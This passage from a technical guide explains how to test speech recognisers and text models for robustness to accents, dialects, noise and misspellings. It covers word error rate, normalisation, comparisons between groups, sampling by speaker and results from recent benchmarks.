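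A test report should give the SNR as a number, because studies label the same noise level differently. Li and colleagues call 10 dB "medium" noise. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), a study of medical recordings, calls 10 dB severe and 30 dB moderate.

The noise should be a recording from a place where people will use the system. Random hiss is easier to generate, but *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) found it a weak substitute for real noise when training speech translation systems. Adding noise to speech does not reproduce echo or the way people often talk louder or more slowly in noisy places.

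### Checking each variant

A changed input is useful only if the correct answer to the original still applies. It should keep the same request, names and numbers, and be something a person might plausibly say or type.

A program can compare names, amounts and dates before and after the change. "Send £50 to Dan" fails the check if a typing error has turned *Dan* into *Dana*, since both are real names and the text no longer shows which one the user meant. A human judge is usually needed to decide whether the request is still the same, and that judge should speak the variety being tested. For their more reliable test sets, Ziems and colleagues had such speakers rewrite faulty conversions or remove the errors.

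A test input's plausibility depends partly on how much of the text was changed. An error in one word out of ten is ordinary on a phone. Zhao and colleagues also tested rates of 40% and 70%, which may help to find a system's breaking point but provide little information about typical users.

Filtering can introduce bias. Li and colleagues used synthetic voices to generate three versions of each query and kept the one that a reference recogniser transcribed best. Human listeners then checked the audio. Keeping the best of three removes botched recordings, but it also favours clips that are easy for recognisers to transcribe.

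Using the same list of dialect features to generate training data and to score the results can also make a test misleading. Han trained a language model to write Korean dialects using synthetic examples, then scored its output by counting known dialect words. The generator could insert any word on the scoring list. By this measure, the synthetic examples achieved 91.8% of the improvement that real dialect data gave. Han then kept a fifth of the dialect words out of the generator and scored the model only on those. The figure fell to 8.1%, while three measures that did not use the list hardly changed, so the first score had mostly measured whether the model had learned the list.

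### Whether synthetic tests predict natural performance

The largest comparison is from image recognition. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some were synthetic, such as added blur or simulated fog, and others were natural, such as new photographs that different people had collected.

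More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first removed that effect. They worked out the accuracy β that ordinary models with a given standard accuracy typically reach on the changed images, and measured how far each model exceeded it:

effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − β(accuracy on standard images)

If models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 68% on the new photographs, a model that scores 70% has an effective robustness of two percentage points. On this measure, performance on synthetic changes only weakly predicted performance on natural ones. The correlation between the average over many synthetic changes and the best-known set of new photographs was 0.24. Training on much more data was the main thing that helped with natural changes, but it did not always work.

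The result is for averages over many synthetic changes. Some single changes, such as brightness, better predicted performance on natural changes, though none did so consistently. The models are from 2020 or earlier, and none processed language.

Training a translation model on artificial errors may not prepare it for real ones. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, put real spelling mistakes into German sentences and had a model translate them into English. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Training on scrambled words and keyboard slips raised the score on keyboard slips to 31.2, but the score on real mistakes was still only 15.6. Of about 40 real mistakes that Belinkov and Bisk examined, 34% came from how words sound, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem*, and 32% were missing letters,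 and their generators produced neither kind.

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added random deletions and insertions to the training errors. This recovered about half of the quality lost to real misspellings in German and about a fifth in Czech. Deletions were the most useful addition. But the same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts, which differ from standard text mainly in vocabulary, grammar and style. The researchers call that result preliminary. Both studies measured how useful synthetic errors are for training, which is not quite the same as how useful they are for testing. Still, the results suggest that synthetic errors are more useful the more closely they resemble real ones, and that a system can handle typing errors well and informal writing badly.

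*Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, November 2026) compares 507 recordings of Turkish volunteers reading sentences aloud with synthetic speech of the same sentences. The full synthetic set made with a stock voice from one speech generator estimated a recogniser's true error rate as accurately as about nine randomly chosen real recordings would.

The best synthetic set copied each speaker's voice and added the background noise and sound quality of the original recording. It was as useful as 122 real recordings (95% confidence interval 49 to 239) in a test of six recognisers, and as useful as 70 in a test of 19. Results varied widely between generators. One generator best reproduced which sentences were hard, but its copies were only as useful as three real recordings because recognisers made far fewer errors on them than on the real speech.

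Synthetic speech reproduced the ranking of the recognisers better than their error rates. The rankings of the 19 recognisers on synthetic and real speech correlated at between 0.78 and 0.95, depending on the voice. This may not hold everywhere, since Tuncer and colleagues cite earlier work in which synthetic speech ranked three recognisers unreliably.

*PolySpeech-100* (2026) is more optimistic, concluding that synthetic speech is a highly reliable substitute for human recordings. It compares results on synthetic speech with results on 300 human recordings in five Chinese dialects and finds a correlation of 0.83. But a correlation can be high even if every error rate on the synthetic speech is far too low. The paper also reports that accuracy on human and synthetic audio differed by less than two percentage points, but for widely spoken languages rather than the dialects.

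The gap can be very large for speakers the generator imitates badly. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a recogniser trained on synthetic children's speech had an error rate of 2.1% on a synthetic test and 16.4% on real children's speech. Part of the difference arose because the same process generated the training voices and the synthetic test voices.

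Simulation works better when it copies a specific situation closely. For *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), four people read the same sentences in a flat and in a studio. The researchers measured how sound travelled from each speaking position to the microphones in the flat and applied these measurements to the studio recordings. One recogniser's error rate was 39.8% on the real recordings and 41.1% on the simulated ones.

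Results on Multi-VALUE's synthetic text also seem close to those on human-checked text. A question-answering model scored 77.2 on standard English, 70.8 on synthetic Indian English and 72.3 after Indian English speakers had corrected the synthetic questions. But because the corrected questions were edited versions of the synthetic ones, the comparison doesn't measure how the model would score on questions that Indian English speakers wrote themselves.

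Synthetic tests are therefore reasonable for checking suspected weaknesses and for a first comparison of systems, but the error rates a team reports should come from a natural sample. A team can measure how far off the synthetic results are for a particular group by making synthetic copies of the natural sample, as Tuncer and colleagues did.

### Word error rate

Word error rate (WER) is the usual score for a transcript. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a reference transcript and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

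WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a patient says "I need to see the nurse today" and the recogniser writes "I need see the new nurse Monday". It has deleted *to*, inserted *new* and substituted *Monday* for *today*. The reference has seven words, so the WER is 3/7, or 43%. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but do not lengthen the reference. It gives all three errors the same weight, as it did with habitual *be*, so a team should also measure whether the system completed the request correctly.

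The usual way to score a set of recordings is to divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. Averaging the rates of separate recordings can give a very different figure. If a recogniser gets a one-word answer wrong and a 19-word answer right, the pooled WER is 5%, but the average of the two rates is 50%.

### How scoring sets a spelling policy

If the reference transcript has "colour" and the recogniser writes "color", plain WER counts an error. Most teams avoid this by normalising both texts before comparing them. This can include removing capitals and punctuation, choosing one spelling and writing "25" as "twenty-five". These rules determine which differences count as errors, so they should follow the team's decisions about which differences to ignore and which to preserve.

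Each language needs its own rules for normalising text before scoring. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes a voice service in Hindi, Telugu and Odia, where the same word can be written with or without a dot under a letter, and the same number as digits or words. The developers wrote the number rules for Telugu and Odia without having native speakers review them, and they warn that error rates in those two languages are comparable only within the study. A recogniser may also write some words in the Latin alphabet when the reference uses the local script. *SN-WER* (2026) found that removing this difference reduced Whisper's word error rate on Odia from 113% to 102%.

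A bad rule can hide real errors. Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, found that the rules OpenAI supplied with Whisper for languages other than English replace a class of characters called "marks" with spaces. In Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Thai, that class includes the signs for most vowels, so the effect is roughly as if an English normaliser turned both *paper* and *piper* into "p p r". Words that differ only in their vowels then match. Splitting words also increases the number of reference words, which lowers the error rate further.

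They scored a small version of Whisper with and without these rules:

| Language | WER without the rules | Fall in WER with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.9% | 21.9 points |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 41.5 points |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 152.2 points |

Normalisation reduced WER by only 5.1 points in English and 3.2 in Finnish. According to Manohar and colleagues, other developers, including Meta, adopted the same rules in their evaluations. Anyone comparing published error rates for these languages needs to know which normaliser each evaluation used.

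When a dialect has no standard spelling, scoring against a single reference marks other valid spellings as wrong, as *Sada-ASR* (2026) notes of dialectal Arabic. In *Speech Recognition Challenge in the Wild* (2017), four people transcribed the same Egyptian Arabic videos and disagreed on about 13% of the words. Multi-reference scoring, which accepts a word if it appears in any of the transcripts, reduced a baseline recogniser's WER from an average of 63.2% to 58.0%.

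The error rate tends to fall as the number of reference transcripts rises. *WERd* (2017) reports error rates of 40–50% for an Arabic recogniser against single transcripts and 25.3% against five together. Some of that fall came from differences other than spelling, such as whether transcribers wrote foreign names like "BBC" in Arabic or Latin letters and whether they left out hesitations. Because several transcripts are expensive, *WERd* also tries a cheaper method that accepts spelling variants collected from social media. Against one of the transcripts, this method lowered the error rate from 46.2% with ordinary scoring to 34.3%. A fair comparison between two dialects needs the same method and the same number of references for both.

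Lenient scoring can also widen the measured difference between groups. Saha, Bao and Patwari (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tested two programs that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. With strict scoring, the average error rate was 41.5% for English, French and Spanish and 56.5% for eight languages with less training data. They then forgave substitutions between similar sounds, using lists that gave priority to English. The average fell to 28.0% for English, French and Spanish but barely changed for the other eight languages, at 56.3%. As a percentage of the lower rate, the difference rose from 36% to about 101%. Saha and colleagues think the lists may have represented acceptable variation in the other languages poorly.

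### Comparing groups

The absolute gap is one group's error rate minus another's. The ratio is one rate divided by the other. These two measures and worst-group performance can favour different systems, as in this invented example:

| System | Group A | Group B | Gap | Ratio | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 | 20% |
| Candidate 1 | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 | 10% |
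| Candidate 2 | 15% | 18% | 3 points | 1.2 | 18% |

Candidate 1 halves group B's errors and narrows the gap, but its error ratio is worse than the current system's because group A's errors fell by a larger proportion. Candidate 2 has the smallest gap and the smallest ratio, yet both groups would be better off with candidate 1. The ratio also depends on whether a team counts errors or successes. Group B's success rate is 89% of group A's with the current system (80/90) and 94% with candidate 1 (90/96), so the inequality shrinks by that measure.

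For someone in group B, the 10% error rate matters more than any comparison with group A. A team choosing between systems should therefore look at worst-group performance first, and use the gap and the ratio to see who benefits from the changes. Reporting each group's error rate lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer. Worst-group performance needs care when there are many small groups, because the highest of many uncertain error estimates is likely to be too high.

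### How many speakers

A test with 3,000 recordings from only ten people mostly measures how well the system handles those ten people. Errors tend to recur with the same speakers, so statistical methods that treat each recording as independent give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, recommend resampling whole blocks of related recordings. If each speaker is a block, the method is:

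1. Group the results by speaker.
2. Draw speakers at random until there are as many as in the original test. The same speaker can be drawn more than once.
3. Calculate the WER from all the recordings of the speakers drawn.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

To compare two systems, each draw should use the same speakers for both. To measure the gap between two groups, each draw should sample the groups separately.

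Liu and Peng tested the method on simulated results, where they knew the true difference between two recognisers. The simulation had 3,000 recordings in blocks of 30, with a correlation of 0.4 between recordings in a block. The 95% intervals that ignored the blocks contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for intervals based on blocks. On real recordings of meetings, using blocks roughly doubled the width of the interval, from 1.67–1.94 points of improvement to 1.51–2.09.

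A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent recordings that a test is equivalent to:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the number of recordings, *m* is the number per speaker, and ρ is the correlation between recordings of the same speaker. Liu and Peng's 3,000 simulated recordings are equivalent to about 238 independent ones. With the same correlation, 3,000 recordings would be equivalent to about 25 if they came from ten speakers and about 650 if they came from 300. Recruiting more speakers therefore helps much more than recording each one for longer.

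The calculation requires knowing which speaker made each recording, and some public collections do not provide this. Tuncer and colleagues had to match speakers by the sound of their voices, and *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) offers a way to infer which recordings are related. Text samples are grouped by writer. In a synthetic test, 20 variants of one sentence also belong in one group, because a system that cannot answer the original will probably fail on most of them.

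The number of speakers needed depends on how much error rates vary from speaker to speaker. Suppose the standard deviation within each of two groups is ten percentage points. With 25 speakers in each group, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the groups is about 5.5 points either way, and with 100 in each it is about 2.8. With only eight in each it is nearly ten points, so the groups could differ seriously even if the measured gap were zero.

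## Test results for speech: accent, dialect and recording conditions

In 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues published the best-known measurement of unequal speech recognition, *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition*. They ran interviews with Black and white Americans through five commercial recognisers. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was as large on identical phrases spoken by both groups, as Mojarad and Tang note, so Koenecke's team attributed it mainly to how the systems modelled sounds. Those systems are long out of date, and later studies have tested whether their successors do better.

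### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* tested 16 speech recognisers, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech to Meta's Omnilingual ASR, on eight sets of recordings that none of the developers had used for testing. For each set, it compared the word error rate (WER) for a standard accent with that for the accent with the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against standard Southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream US English.

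The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the British and Irish set, the gap grew back to its average for the whole period with the most recent releases.

The results for the other six sets are weaker evidence than they look. With 16 systems, a correlation between release date and gap must be stronger than about 0.5 to be significant, so the test could miss a slow improvement. Most of the minority accents are also those of second-language English speakers, so the results provide little evidence about native dialects such as AAE.

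The evidence that newer systems can do worse than older ones is more striking. On one set of simple sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper for speakers whose first language is Nkore, spoken in Uganda. MMS was meant to cover many more languages, and its developers reported that Whisper beat it on some benchmarks. But the average setback between an earlier and a later system on that set was 14.1 points for Nkore-accented speakers and only 2.7 for mainstream US speakers. In all eight sets, the accent with the most errors had a larger average setback than the standard one, and the difference was significant in six. Choosing that accent for the comparison makes this result more likely. Still, mainstream US English had the second-smallest average setback in each of the four sets with 21 or 22 accents.

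The researchers blame the choice of benchmarks. Of the 61 evaluations they counted in the developers' own reports, only 12 considered accent diversity at all. Teams that add languages or tasks to a recogniser use benchmarks to check that nothing important has got worse, but those benchmarks often don't cover minority accents. The researchers therefore describe benchmark choice as an implicit language policy. Meta did evaluate MMS on Common Voice, a multilingual collection with many accents, but it tested on the whole collection, and minority accents of English are a tiny share of that.

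This explanation is plausible, but a recogniser tested on some accents can still perform poorly on others. Three of the nine benchmarks that NVIDIA used for its Canary-Qwen recogniser considered accents. Canary-Qwen's word error rate was still higher than an earlier Whisper version's, by about 7 percentage points for Cantonese-accented speakers and 10 for Nkore-accented speakers.

### Fourteen accents in call-centre conversations

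Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) cover more native varieties in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*. They recorded 128.6 hours of unscripted calls in 14 accents of English, with 156 people role-playing agents and customers. They ran 12 openly available recognisers on the recordings. The table gives the WER of four recognisers for eight of the accents. Qwen3-ASR comes in two sizes, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

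| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Whisper Large v2 | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 5.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 8.1% |
| General US | 5.6% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Southern US | 7.2% | 6.4% | 13.7% | 12.1% |
| AAE | 8.2% | 7.2% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| British | 10.0% | 9.2% | 14.2% | 16.6% |
| Indian | 11.0% | 10.3% | 33.0% | 11.9% |
| Singaporean | 12.4% | 10.9% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
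| Scottish | 12.3% | 11.1% | 17.4% | 17.3% |

All 12 systems did best on Australian speakers. The gap between a system's best and worst accents ranged from 6.4 points for the larger Qwen3-ASR to 23.7 points for Whisper Large v2. Every system made more than twice as many errors on its worst accent as on its best.

Each accent has only 10 to 16 speakers, so a difference of a point or two may be due to the individual speakers rather than the accent. Nine of the ten British speakers and nine of the ten AAE speakers are women. The transcribers used US spelling for every accent, but that probably explains little here, since Australians also use non-US spellings such as *colour*. Beck and colleagues work for AppTek, a speech technology company, but none of the 12 recognisers is AppTek's.

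How a team splits the audio can affect error rates more than the speaker's accent does. Most of these systems need short segments. Whisper Large v3 had an average WER of 10.7% when people marked where each segment began and ended, and 42.9% when a program cut the audio every 30 seconds. WER for the larger Qwen3-ASR hardly changed, at 7.9% and 7.8%.

### Chinese and Arabic dialects

Gaps are far larger for dialects that differ from the standard about as much as a separate language. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 recognisers on six Chinese dialects, with ten hours of natural speech for each. It used character error rate, which is WER calculated on characters instead of words.

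| Dialect | FunASR-Realtime | Whisper Large v3 | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue (Cantonese) | 6.1% | 39.8% | 19.3% |
| Wu | 17.0% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Xiang | 19.9% | 60.6% | 71.3% |
| Jin | 22.8% | 53.8% | 63.5% |
| Min | 27.7% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| Gan | 43.2% | 66.1% | 74.3% |

FunASR-Realtime, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best on all six dialects, and several of the researchers work at Alibaba. The Yue and Wu recordings come from existing collections, so they may have been easier for systems whose developers had already used similar material. The other recordings are new. The Min scores measure something different because the reference texts are translations into Mandarin. Some of the other dialects have no standard written form, which can also raise the measured error. These factors seem unlikely to explain a 50-point difference between two systems on the same recordings.

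*GigaSpeechBench* also includes accented English from YouTube. On these recordings, the larger Qwen3-ASR had a WER of 7.0% for Indian speakers and 24.3% for Scottish speakers, whereas in the call-centre recordings its WERs for the two groups were less than a percentage point apart. How hard an accent is for a recogniser depends on who is speaking, about what, and in what setting, so a buyer cannot rely on one study's figure for Scottish English.

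Error rates for Arabic vary widely with the variety spoken and the type of recording. In *GigaSpeechBench*, the lowest WER was 7.8% on standard Arabic read aloud by Egyptians and 37.1% on YouTube recordings from Egypt. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, which tested 11 current systems in October and November 2026. With default settings, WER was between 2.6% and 14.3% on standard Arabic and between 48.8% and 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Each set had only 20 clips, and spelling differences account for some of the errors. Even so, 14 of the 20 Emirati clips had a WER above 30% with all 11 systems, so switching supplier would not have helped much.

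A setting that improves transcription of standard speech can worsen it for dialect. In tests by Mansoor and colleagues, ElevenLabs' option to remove repeats and filler words cut the word error rate on English recorded in a quiet room from 12.8% to 5.1%, but raised it on Saudi Arabic from 34.8% to 66.0%.

### African accents, names and numbers

*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) collects tests of English in more than 100 African accents. Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 2.0% on LibriSpeech, a standard benchmark of audiobook recordings, and 26.5% on African speakers reading general and medical texts. Some of that difference comes from the medical terms, which are hard to transcribe in any accent. How much comes from accent is unknown, because no comparison group read the same texts.

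Names were much harder to transcribe. On short recordings full of African names, Whisper had a WER of 73.1% and Microsoft's Azure service had 67.2%, compared with 18.1% and 22.4% on spoken numbers. A bank's voice service could therefore have an acceptable average WER and still fail to find most customers' accounts by name.

Sahara V2 did best on names, with a WER of 12.4%. Its developer, Intron Health, ran the tests and published most of the recordings, so the system may have had an advantage from training on similar material. On conversations, NVIDIA's small Parakeet model had a slightly lower WER, 11.2% compared with 12.0% for Sahara V2. But Sahara V2's lead on names is so large that training on African speech probably explains much of it.

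### How vowels and grammar cause errors

*Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) examines speech recognition errors vowel by vowel. People from eastern Tennessee, in southern Appalachia, and from central Pennsylvania read the same two passages aloud. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a tool linguists use to transcribe and analyse speech, and compared the vowel it recognised with the one the speaker intended.

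Many Tennessee speakers take part in the Southern Vowel Shift, in which several vowels have moved together. *Ride* can sound close to "rahd", and the vowel of *bait* moves towards that of *bite*. A recogniser that has learned the usual American vowel positions then mistakes a shifted vowel for a neighbouring one. DARLA made more vowel errors on the Tennessee recordings, and the researchers attributed 50.2% of those errors to the shift. A related study of Appalachia, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition*, found that DARLA's WER was 59.5% for speakers of Southern English and 47.2% for Midland speakers. Both rates are far above those of current commercial systems. The shift should cause errors in any recogniser trained on too little Southern speech, but its share of the errors may be quite different.

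Scott and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial systems. Many people in the Pacific Northwest pronounce *cot* and *caught* alike. Speakers who keep the two vowels apart had different error rates from those who don't, and the effect was largest for African American speakers. The researchers conclude that pronunciation matters more than vocabulary or grammar, but speakers can't use dialect grammar in a fixed frame such as "write ___ today."

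Mojarad and Tang measured pronunciation and grammar together in 10,036 utterances from interviews with AAE speakers. Dropping a final consonant, as in "tes" for "test", made the recogniser less likely to get that word right. But it raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 points, and the increase was not reliable for most of the five systems. Utterances that left out *is* or *are* had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher. In utterances where both features could occur, their effects were additive. People may leave out *is* more often when they speak faster or more casually, so the missing word may not cause the whole difference. A team that collects only read speech will miss this source of error, because the script includes the *is*.

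### Echo, background noise and distance

Speech recognisers now handle some kinds of noise very well. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) added noise and echo to recordings of Americans reading the same sentences on their phones. The larger Qwen3-ASR had a word error rate (WER) of 4.7% on the original recordings, 5.0% with the echo of a very reverberant room, and 7.4% with noise as powerful as the speech (0 dB). An older system, wav2vec 2.0, had a WER of 32.2% even on the original recordings.

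The best systems can transcribe noisy speech more accurately than people. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 listeners to transcribe recordings with a signal-to-noise ratio between −2.5 and 10 dB, and let them pause and replay. The listeners' average error rate was 14.4%, compared with 5.0% for Parakeet and 5.9% for a fast version of Whisper Large v3. Older recognisers did much worse than the listeners on noisy speech, with error rates of 29.8% and 41.8%. On clean speech, the error rate was 4.9% for the listeners and 3.0% for Parakeet.

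The test was fairly small. It used 30 sentences or short passages whose parts were largely unrelated, so listeners lacked much of the context that helps people in conversation. They came from diverse backgrounds and did not know the speakers. The result shows that recognisers can outperform ordinary listeners on clearly spoken English in noise, but they may not outperform people who share the speaker's accent and are following a conversation, such as two Glaswegians talking in a pub.

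Removing noise from the audio first increased errors. Across five noise-removal programs, the listeners' error rate ranged from 18.8% to 31.0%, and Parakeet's ranged from 10.2% to 26.6%. The programs also distort the speech, and the recognisers were probably trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with those distortions.

Other people's voices remain a serious problem. In one test, Mansoor and colleagues used 100 of the replayed audiobook sentences in the VOiCES dataset. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for some of the systems.

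| System | Original | Distant microphone | Distant, with television | Distant, with several people talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Scribe | 2.3% | 7.7% | 10.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.3% | 10.5% | 16.3% | 50.9% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 17.7% | 62.5% |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 3.2% | 8.0% | 29.0% | 85.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 4.3% | 10.1% | 50.4% | 94.9% |

Distance alone added a few points. A television added from under 3 to 40 points, and several people talking added more than 30 for every system. Most of these errors were missing words. Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips with people talking. All the recordings were made in one room with one microphone, so the exact figures will not carry over to a kitchen or a hospital ward. But a team that has tested only with traffic or fan noise can't assume its product works in a waiting room.

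Noise can also widen the gap between accents. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB raised the larger Qwen3-ASR model's word error rate from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian speakers, while the rate for Canadians fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. In very poor audio, the ratio between groups' error rates often shrinks, but only because every group's error rate is high. When the researchers blanked out 30% of each recording, the ratio between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups fell for all nine models they tested. A team should therefore compare error rates across accents at the noise levels its users have.

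There is little evidence on traditional phone lines. Beck and colleagues recorded call-centre conversations over the internet, sampling the audio 16,000 times a second, which keeps the high frequencies that a traditional phone line removes. Ashungafac and colleagues had real call-centre recordings, but only 16, totalling 48 minutes. A doctor's surgery whose patients ring on landlines will have to record some of its calls and test the system on those.

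### Whispering and the software before the recogniser

People whisper to their phones in shared offices and on trains. Mansoor and colleagues compared normal and whispered readings of the same passage by 107 speakers. Five of the 11 systems had almost the same word error rate (WER) on both. Zoom Scribe's WER rose by 24 points and Qwen3-ASR's by 31, nearly all of it from missing words. Zoom Scribe had performed best with people talking in the background, so a good result in one difficult condition does not predict the result in another.

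The fault lay in the voice activity detector that the researchers ran in front of Qwen3-ASR. This small program decides which parts of the audio contain speech, and it was discarding the whispers. On a smaller set of 16 whispered messages, relaxing the detector's settings cut the share of missing words from 32.2% to 5.7% without adding errors on normal speech. A similar detector in front of Whisper raised its WER on those messages from 10.1% to 51.4%. When one group of users has many missing words, the team should check what audio reaches the recogniser before retraining anything.

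### Invented text

Some recognisers write words that nobody said. Whisper is the best-documented case. It relies partly on the text it has already written, so it can continue without support from the audio. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) reports that Whisper adds text in silent stretches and after the recording has ended, and that the added text can differ between two runs with the same settings. In the noise tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that a single recording had more than 20 errors for every word spoken.

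Speech recognition models can add words that the speaker didn't say, and they can do this more for some accents than others. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper Large v3 added 495 words, about 10% of the number spoken. Its rate for US and Canadian accents was below 1%. Ginjala and colleagues classed 43% of the added words as repetition loops and 9% as invented content. In one case the speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" and Whisper wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens", which a reader would have no reason to doubt. The five newer models that combine an audio component with a large language model had rates of at most 3.1% on the same recordings.

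Pauses can also increase errors. When the researchers inserted silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the smallest Whisper model they tested made about four times as many errors on African-accented speech, but its errors on Canadian speech hardly changed. This matters for people who pause often, such as those searching for words in a second language.

Newer designs still produce invented text. Ashungafac and colleagues tested 19 systems on speech-free clips from African parliaments, and all but Sahara V2 wrote text. Clips of silence and background noise are easy to make, so every test set should include some.

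### Age and impaired speech

*GigaSpeechBench* has separate recordings of children and older adults. The lowest WER was 17.9% for children speaking English and 13.5% for older adults. The benchmark has no matching recordings of younger adults, so these figures do not show how much of the error comes from age.

Evidence on impaired speech is much scarcer than evidence on accents. *WhisperD* (2025) gave four Whisper models extra training on the speech of people with dementia. WER on the test recordings fell by an average of 0.43, so better training data could prevent many of the original models' errors. But the retrained models also transcribed far more of the speakers' "um"s and "uh"s. If the reference transcripts include those, part of the improvement is a change in transcription style. The result is also weak evidence about people with a stammer or slurred speech, whose difficulties are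 different.

### Whether larger models close the gaps

Developers often expect larger models and more training data to solve these problems without special effort, and the best evidence for this comes from comparing model sizes within one family. In the call-centre test, the larger Qwen3-ASR and the larger of two IBM Granite models each had a lower WER than their smaller versions for all 14 accents. Ginjala and colleagues found that moving to the larger Qwen3-ASR cut the ratio between its worst and best accents from 2.72 to 1.82. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) reports that larger Whisper models made fewer errors on second-language speakers under every training method the researchers tried, and that the methods designed to treat accents fairly made less difference as the models grew.

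Lower error rates for everyone can leave the inequality between speakers unchanged. In the call-centre test, the ratio between Qwen3-ASR's error rates on its worst and best accents was 2.3 for the smaller model and 2.4 for the larger. For Granite, the gap was 12.7 points for the smaller model and 12.6 for the larger. Mojarad and Tang found that larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors on AAE overall, but that leaving out *is* or *are* did not reliably cause fewer extra errors. For wav2vec 2.0, the omission added 11.1 points with the smaller model and 13.0 with the larger. The models they tested are older, though, and none is as large as those in current products.

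Sometimes a larger or newer model is worse for a particular group. Whisper's WER on Indian-accented recordings fell from 17.6% with the small model to 13.2% with the medium one, then rose to 19.0% with Large v3, mainly because of invented text. In the call-centre test, however, WER for Indian speakers fell from 33.0% with Large v2 to 11.9% with Large v3. The newer version also improved for General US, Canadian and Australian speakers, but did worse on seven of the other accents, including AAE and British English. Whisper's results depend heavily on how the audio is cut up, so some of these changes may be due more to the set-up than to the accents.

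*AfriSpeech-MultiBench* also reports that larger openly available models did worse on African speech than smaller ones. This is weak evidence that scale reduces accuracy, because several of the largest models had a WER above 85% on long conversations but did about as well as the others on short recordings, which suggests that they could not process long audio.

Speech language models still answer more accurately for some accents than others. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested how well two commercial models answered spoken questions. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88.1% when it had a Mandarin accent, which is nearly twice as many wrong answers. The voices were synthetic, so results for real speakers may be better or worse.

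Part of the dispute over whether newer designs are helping is whether the error rate for the worst-served group matters more than the gap between groups. When Ginjala and colleagues tested models on sentences read aloud by Americans, Whisper Large v3 had a word error rate of 10.3% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger Qwen3-ASR model had rates of 8.5% and 2.8%, so it made fewer errors for Black speakers than Whisper did, but had a larger gap.

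Larger models usually reduce errors for most groups, but they do not reliably make error rates equal across groups. Training data seems to matter at least as much as model size. FunASR-Realtime's lead on Chinese dialects and Sahara V2's lead on African names both suggest this, although neither developer's rivals disclose enough about their data to confirm it. Given these setbacks, a team that replaces its recogniser with a newer version should rerun its accent tests before switching.

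## Test results for text: spelling, dialect, jargon and phrasing

A typed message reaches a language model exactly as the user wrote it, without speech-recognition errors, but the model still has to process misspellings, dialect grammar, jargon and unusual ways of asking for something. How much each of these matters can surprise developers. In one recent test, formal wording made an email assistant perform much worse, while casual wording did no measurable harm.

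### From a misspelling to tokens

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, takes its list of tokens from a large sample of text. Frequent words usually get their own token, and the tokeniser splits rarer words into pieces. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the word "young" is one token, but the typing error "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". During training, the model learned what "young" means from many sentences that contain it, but the typing error gives it two tokens that have nothing to do with age.

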